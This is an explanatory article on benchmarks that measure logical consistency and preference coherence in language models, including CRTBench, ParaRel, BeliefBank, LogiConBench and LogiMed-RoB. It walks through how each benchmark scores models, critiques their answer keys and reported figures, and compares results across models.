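# Benchmarks for Logical Consistency and Preference Alignment in Language Models

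## What do these benchmarks measure?

Benchmarks for logical consistency and preference alignment test whether a language model's answers agree with one another, whether its choices reflect a consistent set of preferences, and whether people would make the same choices.

A benchmark has fixed questions, a fixed prompt (the text that presents each question to the model) and a rule for turning the answers into a score. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces a small benchmark of 350 base questions, each with four rewordings. Every question comes with the same instruction to reply with exactly one of "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A short program extracts the reply from the model's text, and a base question and its four rewordings pass as a group only if all five replies are correct.

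Fixing these parts in advance lets laboratories repeat each other's tests and compare models they never ran side by side. Otherwise a model might score higher only because its testers worded the prompt more helpfully. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for such tests as "only beginning to emerge". A practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, covers neither how to build an evaluation nor how to interpret its results. So a standard procedure can make scores comparable without establishing a test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the property in its name.

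### Three standards for an answer

A tester can compare a model's answer with an answer key, with the model's own other answers, or with the judgments of people.

Gold labels are the answers that a benchmark's makers count as correct. Accuracy is the share of questions for which a model's answer matches the gold label.

A model's answers are logically consistent if they can all be true together, which can be tested by comparing them with each other. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) made an early distinction between consistency and accuracy in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. They call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with the known truth, and predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. Checking for broken rules doesn't require correct answers, so they could run the check on unlabelled sentences.

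Consistency is a relation between answers, so benchmarks score it on question sets, which are groups of questions whose answers logically constrain one another. Set-level consistency is the share of question sets that pass the benchmark's test for the whole set. That test varies by benchmark. Gu and Chen require five correct answers, so a model that gave five consistent but wrong answers would fail.

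Many questions, such as which of two summaries reads better, have no answer key. For these, a tester can measure preference coherence, the degree to which a model's choices are consistent with each other, regardless of whose values they express. Preference alignment is the degree to which the choices match those of a specified group of people. The tester needs to specify the group because professional editors and paid online participants, for example, may choose differently.

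### A contradiction in three answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model, in three separate conversations, whether each of these statements is true: "If it rains, the ground is wet", "It is raining" and "The ground is wet". The model answers yes, yes and no. The first two statements entail the third, meaning that if both are true, the third must be true as well. The model's answers therefore contradict each other.

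Suppose a model is asked three yes-or-no questions: whether rain always wets the ground, whether it is raining, and whether the ground is wet. Of the eight possible patterns of answers, only yes, yes, no is contradictory. On a dry day with dry ground, the correct pattern is yes, no, no. A model that contradicts itself by answering yes, yes, no then gets two answers right, one more than a model that answers yes to all three without contradiction. The contradiction also does not show which answer is wrong, because changing any one of the three would remove it.

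The same example can test different things depending on how the researcher presents it. Gu and Chen state in the prompt that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then ask only about the ground, so the model has to reason from what it has just read. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes a benchmark that asks about the premises and the conclusion in separate queries. The prompt for the conclusion doesn't include the premises, so the benchmark tests whether the model's answers are logically consistent across conversations.

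The rules of logic make it easy to write many such question sets. The contrapositive of a conditional swaps its two halves and negates both, so "If it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining." The two statements are true in exactly the same situations, so anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. Implication is also transitive: if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey of the field by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), describes a transitivity failure in Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021. Macaw answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?", but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". In a more direct contradiction from the same survey, LLaMA-2-70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

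### Three summaries in a circle

Preferences can also be inconsistent. Developers often compare texts with a judge model, a language model that picks the better of two texts. Suppose a judge model compares three summaries of one article, two at a time, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These choices violate transitivity, which requires a judge that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C.

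None of the three choices is an error by itself, and there may be no correct answer to any of them. They become a problem when someone tries to use them. Suppose an editor picks a winner by knockout, comparing two summaries first and then comparing the winner with the third. If the editor starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the editor starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If the editor starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The summary left out of the first round always wins, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons.

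Developers train a reward model to score responses as people would, and often use its scores to train other models. When a reward model gives each response its own score, its preferences are always transitive because numbers have an order. If it scores A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C. It may still give scores that no reader would agree with.

### How the properties come apart

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark in which a model fills the blank in paraphrases such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". The consistency score is the share of paraphrase pairs that get the same answer, right or wrong, so a program can be perfectly consistent and usually wrong. A baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question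 was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, a well-known model of the time, was 48.1% accurate and only 61.1% consistent, and it gave the right answer under every paraphrase for just 29.5% of the facts.

Gu and Chen's results for GPT-5.4-mini show the opposite case, high accuracy with frequent contradictions. With reasoning turned off, the model answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the groups. A group passes only if its base answer is correct, so in 38.6% of groups (98.9% minus 60.3%) the model got the base question right and at least one rewording wrong. Although the test also requires correctness, these failures are real contradictions because the correct answers within a group follow from one another.

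*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) uses ten invented examples to show how a model's consistency can vary while its accuracy stays the same. A model judges whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing, then judges the same ten pairs with the sentences swapped. It gets eight right each time. If it makes its two mistakes on the same pairs in both rounds, no answer changes and the inconsistency is zero. If it makes them on different pairs, four of the ten answers change. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them.

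In 2019, Li and colleagues found a large gap between a model's accuracy and its consistency. The model labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and it scored about 90% on a standard test. They then gave it unlabelled sentences in threes. If the first sentence entails the second and the second contradicts the third, then the first must also contradict the third. In about 46% of the cases where the model's own labels met both conditions, it did not label the first as contradicting the third. The two figures come from different sets of sentences, so harder sentences may account for part of the gap.

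*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. It then tests whether the model stays with its choice. Larger size alone did not make models do better on this test.

A model's preferences can also be consistent without matching people's. If a judge model always preferred the longer summary, its choices would be transitive, meaning that if it preferred A to B and B to C, it would also prefer A to C. But it would satisfy only readers who like long summaries. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found a less extreme gap in several older models that compared summaries in pairs. Llama-2-7B's choices were transitive in 88.3% of samples of five summaries but matched human judgments on only 57.5% of pairs, where chance would give about 50%. GPT-3.5 matched human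 judgments more often (66.3%) but was less transitive (82.5%).

Matching people's preferences doesn't guarantee that a model is coherent, because a group's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three readers rank three summaries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that sided with the majority on every pair would be perfectly aligned with this group, but its choices would not form a consistent ranking.

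All of these differ from repeatability, which is giving the same answer to the same prompt twice. A model that answers yes, yes, no to the rain questions a hundred times in a row is repeatable but contradicts itself every time. Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Gu and Chen set the temperature to zero for GPT-5.4-mini, so chance is unlikely to explain its conflicts. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests that change the input from tests that run one input several times. They warn that a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency in repeated runs, because it makes a model more likely to pick words it would normally be unlikely to pick.

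The two properties may still be related. Liu and colleagues sampled ten answers, each with reasoning, for every comparison and measured how often the answers matched the majority answer. Models whose answers matched the majority more often tended to have more transitive preferences on all three datasets.

### From ParaRel to the current suites

ParaRel, from early 2021, covers 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth, with 328 sentence patterns that experts checked by hand. Later that year Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, went from paraphrases to rules that link different facts. They collected 2,612 rules, for example that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a bird and a fish, together with 12,525 true or false statements about 85 animals and plants. Their score is

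consistency = 1 − (rules broken ÷ rules that apply),

where a rule applies only if the model accepts its condition. A model that calls a swallow a bird and then breaks two of the ten rules that apply scores 0.8. Kassner and colleagues describe many of their labels as "silver" because everyday rules have exceptions, so a model that breaks one may occasionally be right. They also found that context could repair an answer. Macaw claimed that swallows have gills, but answered correctly after a reminder that swallows are not fish.

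BECEL followed in 2022 with 19 test cases across six kinds of language task. It covers paraphrase, negation, swapped inputs and transitivity. It also covers what Jang and colleagues call additive consistency, meaning that if two texts get the same label, the combined text should too. Not every rule applies to every task. For instance, a sentence about a footballer's contract is still a sports story when negated. No model did well on all the cases, and larger models did not always beat smaller ones. When judging whether two sentences meant the same, RoBERTa-large was inconsistent on 8.4% of paraphrased examples and 84.2% of negated ones, so a model can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another.

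Novikova and colleagues reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency; some papers coined their own and others gave none. Jang and colleagues' "factual consistency" requires agreement with the facts, so it is close to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues include agreement with established knowledge in their definition of logical consistency, so ParaRel's dummy model would not count as consistent. Two scores with the same name may therefore measure different behaviour.

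Newer suites have added scale and more complicated logic. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh et al., 2025) introduced three datasets that combine facts from knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) into compound claims. *LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026) released 280,000 examples from a program that can generate more without limit. The older ideas remain in use. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) presents five sets of tests, including transitivity, negation and mutual exclusion, modelled on papers from 2018 to 2021. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests the simplest rule, negation, by pairing questions from six existing benchmarks, including questions about images, with their negations.

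## Do models contradict themselves across linked logic questions?

Models do contradict themselves, but how often depends heavily on the benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, failed 3.1% of the question sets on one benchmark. On another, the best of eighteen models failed more than half. The benchmarks differ in how they link the questions and in what counts as passing a set.

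### One question in five versions

The easiest way to link questions is to reword one using a rule that determines how the new answer relates to the original. Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench, does this with 350 families, each containing a base question and four rewordings, for a total of 1,750 questions. Here is their family for the rain example, with the rules slightly shortened. Every version also states that it is raining.

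| Version | Rule in the prompt | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it's raining, the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Answer-reversing negation | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
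| Passive voice | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The contrapositive version changes the premise but not the question, so the model has to make a different inference. In the base version, the model can infer wet ground directly from rain, while in the contrapositive version it has to recognize that dry ground would mean no rain, which contradicts the prompt. The passive version changes only the grammar and serves as a control. If a model failed it as often as the others, the problem would be rewording itself.

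The families fall into seven categories of 50: simple conditionals like the one about rain, syllogisms, statements with "all" and "some", De Morgan's laws (which turn "not both" into "at least one not"), chains of several inferences, stacked negations, and fallacies such as concluding that an animal is a dog because it is a mammal. Gu and Chen checked the families by hand, but they did not measure whether independent reviewers would agree on the labels.

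One of their printed examples shows why a second reviewer would have helped. In the set of questions about a dog, the base question is whether the animal is necessarily a dog, and the version meant to reverse the answer is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The correct answer to both is no. The label is right, but the second question isn't the negation of the first, so a mistake on it would reveal little about how a model handles negation.

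### Which rewordings cause the failures

Gu and Chen tested five models in April 2026, running two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the last four columns gives the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and that column's rewording correctly.

| Model | Base accuracy (%) | All five right (%) | Contrapositive (%) | Double negation (%) | Reversing negation (%) | Passive (%) |
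|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
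| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

Gu and Chen conclude that logical operations cause the inconsistency and that surface rewording is easy for models. This holds for the OpenAI models. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, failed the contrapositive in about 80 of 290 families and the passive in about 4 of 300. The conclusion is much less clear for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse on the passive than on the contrapositive, and for Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores on the two are about a point apart.

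Some of the failures on negated questions may come from ambiguity in English. A speaker who answers "No" to "Is the ground not wet?" may mean that the ground is not wet, or may be rejecting that suggestion. CRTBench's key allows only the second meaning. The double negation is also ambiguous, because people often use "Is it not the case that ...?" to invite agreement, like "Isn't it the case that ...?" On that reading, the right answer to the wet-ground question is "No", but the key has "Yes". The capital letters favour the literal reading, but a one-word reply doesn't show which reading the model took. This ambiguity can't explain the contrapositive failures in families like the rain one, where the question is simply "Is the ground wet?"

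Reasoning before answering helps, though unevenly. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling the model to think step by step raised it only to 61.7% and did not help GPT-5.4. Gu and Chen take this as a sign that the gap reflects the models' abilities rather than the prompting, but one alternative prompt is weak evidence for that. The same instruction did reduce contradictions in *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models*, though it did not eliminate them. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, it reduced contradictions on deductive questions but increased them on abductive ones, which ask for the most likely explanation of some facts.

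### The collapse on "all" and "some"

GPT-5.4 did no better overall with high reasoning effort because its pass rate on the quantifier families, which depend on "all" and "some", fell from 92% to 20%. Its pass rate rose from 50% to 94% on stacked negations, from 84% to 98% on fallacies and from 86% to 100% on simple conditionals.

Without reasoning, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions. With reasoning, it gave that answer 119 times, and all 119 were wrong according to the answer key. Its other 131 answers were correct, so it never answered yes instead of no, or no instead of yes. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging, meaning that the model treats valid inferences as unsettled.

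The answer key could also be at fault. Suppose a question states that all A are B and asks whether some A are B. In traditional logic the answer is yes, because "all A are B" assumes that some A exist. Modern logic drops that assumption, so "all dragons breathe fire" is true if there are no dragons, and it doesn't follow that some dragon breathes fire. A model that reasoned longer might take this into account and answer, correctly by the modern standard, that the premises don't determine whether some A are B.

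This is a conjecture, because the paper prints no quantifier family and Gu and Chen have promised to release the questions only once a venue accepts it. Their counts also fit the conjecture imperfectly. The abstentions fell on 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 each of the answer-reversing negations and the quantifier rewrites (a rewording specific to this category), but only 5 of the 50 contrapositives. A doubt about whether any A exist should affect every version of a question about equally, unless the wording of the contrapositives removes it. And o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, agreed with the answer key on 90% of quantifier rewrites.

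If the answer key is wrong on the 50 quantifier families, the finding that reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 no longer holds. Excluding those families, GPT-5.4 passes 97.7% of families with reasoning and 85.7% without it, a gain of 12 points.

### Sets that join several facts

Other benchmarks link different facts instead of rewording one question. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 493 question sets and 1,904 questions in six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. A model might accept every link in a chain of implications but reject the conclusion. GPT-4.1 did best of eighteen models, with 46.7% set-level consistency and 83.0% accuracy. Across all eighteen, the two scores differed by 36 to 57 points.

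The 46.7% is hard to compare with CRTBench's figures because the benchmark's abstract gives no pass rule for a set. If a set passes only when every answer is right, a model with 83% accuracy will fail many sets of four questions through unrelated mistakes. *FormInv*, a protocol for testing mathematics benchmarks with paraphrases, attributes most of the spread between models' set-level scores to this accumulation of errors. The ranking is also odd, because GPT-4.1 outscored the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, as well as the reasoning model o3, whereas the reasoning model o4-mini led CRTBench by a wide margin.

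ECF-Bench, the benchmark in *Entailment Closure Failures*, counts a failure only when a model affirms the premises and then denies a conclusion that follows from them. Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, certified the labels for the benchmark's 3,200 test suites. Seven models failed at rates from 17% to 58%, depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning. A model that gets a premise wrong but reasons correctly from it doesn't count as contradicting itself, so these failures are better evidence of contradiction than a score that requires every answer to be right.

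Ghosh et al. built their question sets from the words "not", "and" and "or". A model is consistent on "p and q" if it accepts the compound exactly when it accepts both parts, and on "p or q" if it accepts the compound exactly when it accepts at least one. Llama2-7B broke the first rule when it accepted two statements about artistic gymnastics together but rejected one of them when asked about it alone, which is a contradiction whether or not the statements are true.

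Ghosh et al.'s test for "not" is weaker. To negate a fact from the database, they keep the subject and swap the object, so "the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" becomes a claim that the capital is some other place. The test counts a model as consistent if it accepts one claim and rejects the other. But the two claims aren't opposites, since both would be false if the capital were a third city. With awards, both can be true, because one prize may honour many films. A model that rejects both claims therefore fails the test, even though it may be ignorant without contradicting itself, while a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes.

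Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models even simpler questions, about the order of points on a line or a plane and relations in a family tree. They draw each answer as an arrow from one object to another, so a loop means that the model has contradicted itself. Their score measures the share of arrows that would have to change to make the answers consistent. For example, if a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, one of the three arrows has to be reversed. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this score separates a model with one stray answer from a model whose answers have no order at all. The smaller models were all highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent.

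### Case files and the cost of revision

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) measured consistency without requiring correct answers. They wrote 390 case files of facts and rules on topics such as meeting schedules or building access. A bundle is about five questions on the same file. For each question, the model must label a statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it or unknown.

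In the scoring, an answer of "entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" commits it to nothing. A program called a solver then tests whether these commitments and the facts of the case, written as logical formulas, can all be true together. If they can, the bundle passes. The revision cost is the average number of commitments that would have to change for a bundle to pass.

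Suppose a model answers that two meetings may overlap, and later answers that no overlap exceeds the room's capacity. If the file implies that these two meetings together would exceed it, the bundle fails. Withdrawing the first answer repairs the bundle, which counts as one change.

The check includes the facts of the case, so a bundle fails if a single answer conflicts with the file, even when the model's answers agree with each other. Some failures are therefore mistakes rather than contradictions between answers. But a model that answers "unknown" to every question passes every bundle.

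Salla and colleagues also used the solver to repair answers as the model gave them. When a new answer makes the commitments impossible, the solver picks out a small group that conflict, and the model gets that group back with a request to revise. The procedure prefers to change the latest answer and withdraws earlier ones only if it has to. After two failed attempts the latest answer becomes "unknown". For DeepSeek-R1 the results were:

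| Method | Accuracy | Bundles that pass | Revision cost | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 answers | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

The four other models in the full comparison improved by similar amounts. Taking the majority of 20 answers gave the best accuracy but barely improved the bundle scores, since each question is voted on separately. The solver's large gain is somewhat expected, because the repair works directly on the property that the score measures.

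Salla and colleagues report that their method does not succeed by answering "unknown" more often, since the share of those answers stayed at 17–19%. That is hard to reconcile with their separate run on eight models, in which the check alone raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent bundles from 62% to 92%. They describe this version as one that falls back on "unknown". Fixing 30 bundles in every 100 requires changing at least 30 of about 510 answers, or 6%, yet the share of "unknown" answers rose by only one point. They don't explain the difference. They also write in one place that solvers verified all the labels, and in another that solvers checked a sample of 50 cases. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact sizes need a replication.

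### Repairing answers without a solver

Solvers need formulas, and translating sentences into formulas introduces new errors. Many methods for fixing contradictions therefore use natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text entails or contradicts another. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) had a model propose several candidate answers to each question. A second model estimated which candidates were compatible, and the system chose the combination that best fitted both the first model's confidence and those estimates. The system built on BeliefBank, for which people had to supply the rules by hand, according to Cheng and colleagues.

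ConsistencyBench includes a repair method of this type that needs no training and uses NLI to find contradictions before repairing the answers. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by 6.6 points on average, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose by 2.8 points on average. The average consistency gain still leaves most of the gap of 36 to 57 points.

Checking answers in pairs can miss contradictions among three or more answers. For example, "if it rains, the ground is wet", "it is raining" and "the ground is not wet" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) instead searches for the smallest groups of claims that cannot all be true, using language models in place of a solver to judge the groups.

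Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, focused on a single rule. Given some premises, a model labels a statement true, false or unknown. If the statement is true, its negation must be false, and vice versa; if it is unknown, its negation must be unknown too. Their method, CGD-PD, asks the model about both the statement and its negation. When one answer is definite and the other is "unknown", the model reconsiders the "unknown", and if it still gives that answer, the method derives the label from the definite one. When both answers are definite but contradict each other, the method uses a further prompt to choose between them.

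A model that answers "unknown" to both questions obeys the rule, so a consistency check alone can't detect excessive caution. When both answers are "unknown", CGD-PD has the model reconsider, then answer a yes-or-no question about each side. It gives a definite label only if exactly one side gets a yes.

Huang, Hou and colleagues tested the method on 204 examples from FOLIO, a set of logic problems, using the versions in formal notation so that negation would be unambiguous. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 (9 more correct answers) and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14 more). Among questions that had a definite answer, the share Claude answered with "unknown" fell from 72.6% to 53.3%. But Claude also gave definite answers to 21 questions whose correct label was "unknown", up from 13. The method used between four and five model calls per question, while the baseline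 used one. They did not compare it with asking the original question repeatedly for the same number of calls, so part of the gain may come from the extra calls rather than the logic.

Some methods give the model a memory. *LogicVault* describes a system that stores a model's earlier answers as formulas, checks each new answer against them with Z3, and returns any conflict to the model. The system reduced contradictions by 78% across six models. In *Entailment Closure Failures*, two lighter measures, repeated sampling and a reminder of the earlier premises, cut GPT-4's violation rate from 18.7% to 9.1%. However, the reminder changes the test, because the model no longer judges the conclusion independently of the premises.

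Further training (fine-tuning) can also make models more consistent. Ghosh et al. fine-tuned models on simple facts and raised consistency by 14% on average, and the improvement carried over to compound claims that the models had not seen. For Llama2-70B and GPT-4o, clearer instructions were usually enough.

### When a rulebook defines consistency

In most fields people can argue about which answers commit a speaker to which others, but in one area of medicine a written procedure settles it. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a tool called RoB 2.0 for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. An assessor answers 22 detailed questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Some questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns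 or high risk in each of five domains, and the worst domain generally sets the overall rating.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark based on this procedure. Its consistency test has 626 assessments of 201 trials. Each model answers the detailed questions and directly rates the domains and the whole trial. A program then applies Cochrane's rules to the model's answers and compares the resulting ratings with the model's own. A model could misread the trial completely and still pass if its ratings followed from its wrong answers.

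Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten models, handled the conditional questions correctly 98.88% of the time, but only 45.13% of its assessments were free of violations throughout. The share was 23.80% for GPT 5.1 and zero for Llama 3.3 70B. Huang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to small errors that compound through the chain, but according to their own figures, most of Gemini's loss occurred in one step, the move from detailed answers to domain ratings. Gemini made no mistake on the conditional questions in 89% of its assessments, and its overall rating followed the rule in 99.64%, but all five domain ratings matched its own answers in only 46.75%. The weakest domain, which concerns departures from the intended treatment, matched in 58.48%.

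Cochrane's standards allow some mismatches. The tool's rules propose a rating for each domain, and the overall rating can be worse than any single domain's when several domains raise concerns. The benchmark's formula sets the overall rating to that of the worst domain, so a model that gave a worse overall rating for this reason would lose the point.

A separate set of 1,048 items, based on the older RoB 1.0, tests whether models can quote the evidence behind a rating. Between 32% and 48% of all predictions had the right rating but a quotation that didn't closely match the one human experts had chosen. Huang, Tang and colleagues call these blind guesses. Their share depends on how close a match is required. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 3.1% under the loosest standard and 46.5% under the strictest. Even when the quotation did match, the models gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases.

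Because the rules are explicit, a program can apply them in the model's place. When Huang, Tang and colleagues enforced the rules on the models' outputs, accuracy improved by 2% to 24%, depending on the model.

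## Can models tell which statements can be true together?

The best models can usually tell whether a few statements can all be true together. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were right about nine times in ten on sets of two to five statements. But logical consistency is a property of a model's own answers, and a model that is good at finding contradictions in the statements it is given may still contradict itself.

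*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* found that further training on code and mathematics made models better at standing by their own choices but also increased their logical failures.

LogiConBench (Chen et al., ICLR 2026) mainly tests this ability. In two of its three tasks, a model receives a set of statements and has to work out which of them can be true or false together, without having to say whether it believes any of them.

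### How LogiConBench builds a question

A program starts with a simple statement, p, and adds "not p", "p and q" and "p or q". It then expands each new formula in the same way. The formulas become points in a graph, linked by their logical relations. For example, "p and q" implies "p", "p" implies "p or q", and "p" contradicts "not p".

The program picks two to five formulas that lie close together in the graph, because distant ones would barely constrain each other. It finds the shortest route that joins them, tries every combination of true and false for the formulas on the route, and discards any that breaks a link. This leaves a list of consistent labellings. A labelling marks each statement as true or false, and is consistent if all its marks can be right at once.

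Suppose the program picks "p and q", "p" and "not p". Three statements have 2³ = 8 labellings. "p" and "not p" need opposite labels, which rules out four of them. "p and q" can't be true when "p" is false, which rules out one more. Three are left:

| "p and q" | "p" | "not p" | When this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | p and q both hold |
| False | True | False | p holds but q doesn't |
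| False | False | True | p doesn't hold |

The program then rewrites formulas into equivalent ones, for example turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q". Chen et al. sampled 40,000 sets, and rewriting brought the released collection to 280,000. Finally, templates turn the formulas into English. They fill the simple statements with random nouns, verbs and adjectives, and turn "A and B" into "First, A. Second, B."

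In the discriminative task, the model receives a set of statements with one labelling and has to classify that labelling as consistent or contradictory. Half of the labellings are consistent. In the enumerative task, the model has to list every consistent labelling. Exact accuracy is the share of sets for which the model's list matches the answer key completely.

The generative task comes closest to testing whether a model's own statements are consistent with each other. The model gets several groups of facts and writes ten new statements about each group. A program then checks every combination of one statement from each group to see whether all the statements in it are true given the facts. Grok 4 Fast passed 83.6% of these checks with two groups and 42.7% with five. However, a statement that misreports the facts fails even if it agrees with everything else the model wrote, so this task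 doesn't isolate consistency either.

### A possible flaw in the answer key

Each link in the graph relates only two formulas. That is enough for the example above, but it can miss contradictions among three formulas. Suppose a labelling marks "p" as true, "q" as true, and "p and q" as false. These labels can't all be correct, but they break no link, because "p and q" implies each of the other formulas and neither of those alone implies "p and q". The program, as Chen et al. describe it, would count the labelling as consistent. More links between pairs wouldn't help, since any two of the three labels can be correct together.

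A key with this flaw would mark some contradictions as consistent, so a model that reasoned correctly would lose points on the labellings marked consistent. Most of the points that strong models lose are on these labellings. With five statements and no examples in the prompt, GPT-5 matched the key on 96.6% of the inconsistent labellings but only 78.4% of the consistent ones. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 95.3% and 63.7%.

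A model that reports contradictions too readily would show the same gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the key is flawed. Qwen3-235B's results also suggest that the key isn't badly flawed. Given examples with the reasoning written out, the model agreed with the key on 98.7% of consistent and 89.9% of inconsistent labellings of three statements. Chen et al. have released their code and data, so someone could settle the question by checking the labels with a solver such as Z3.

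The version they submitted for review also contains slips. In one passage the arrows are reversed, so that "p or q" implies "p". A later example has the arrows right, but the labellings it lists as consistent include one in which "p" is true and "p or not u" is false. These are probably misprints. If the data had the same reversed arrows, the leading models' answers would be unlikely to match the answer key as often as they do.

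### Scores below chance

Chen et al. say the most advanced models consistently score 85% to 95% on the discriminative task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of their fourteen models, with zero and three examples in the prompt.

| Model | 2 statements, no examples | 2 statements, 3 examples | 5 statements, no examples | 5 statements, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 94.4 | 92.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
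| GPT-5 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 85.2 | 57.1 | 86.8 |
| o3-mini | 49.8 | 75.9 | 40.2 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 57.6 | 31.2 | 41.6 |

The claim roughly fits Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro only when the prompt includes examples.

GPT-4o's 33% is well below chance. Half of the labellings are consistent, so a model that guessed at random or always gave the same answer would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 36.9% on one half and 29.0% on the other. Either it tended to pick the wrong answer, which would require some ability to tell consistent labellings from inconsistent ones, or many of its replies counted as neither yes nor no.

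Chen et al. report how many replies were unreadable in the other two tasks, but not in this one. When they trained small models on this task, their scoring rule allowed three answers: "correct", "incorrect" and "unknown". The main test may also have allowed "unknown", in which case a random guess would be right a third of the time, which is about GPT-4o's score. This is speculation, but anyone with the saved replies could easily check it.

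A variant of the task, in which the model has to fill in one missing label, gives better evidence that Gemini's low score wasn't a failure of logic. With two statements and no examples, Gemini scored 89.0% on this variant, compared with 58.7% when it had to judge a complete labelling. The three examples therefore probably taught it how to answer rather than how to reason. o3-mini's results are also hard to explain by logical skill alone. Its score on two statements rose from 49.8% to 75.9% with three examples, then fell to 51.7% when the examples included the reasoning.

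Some scores on the missing-label variant are also below chance. At least one of the two possible labels must complete a consistent labelling, so random guessing would be right at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 11.2% with two statements. Scores below 40% are well below chance, though Chen et al. describe them as near random guessing.

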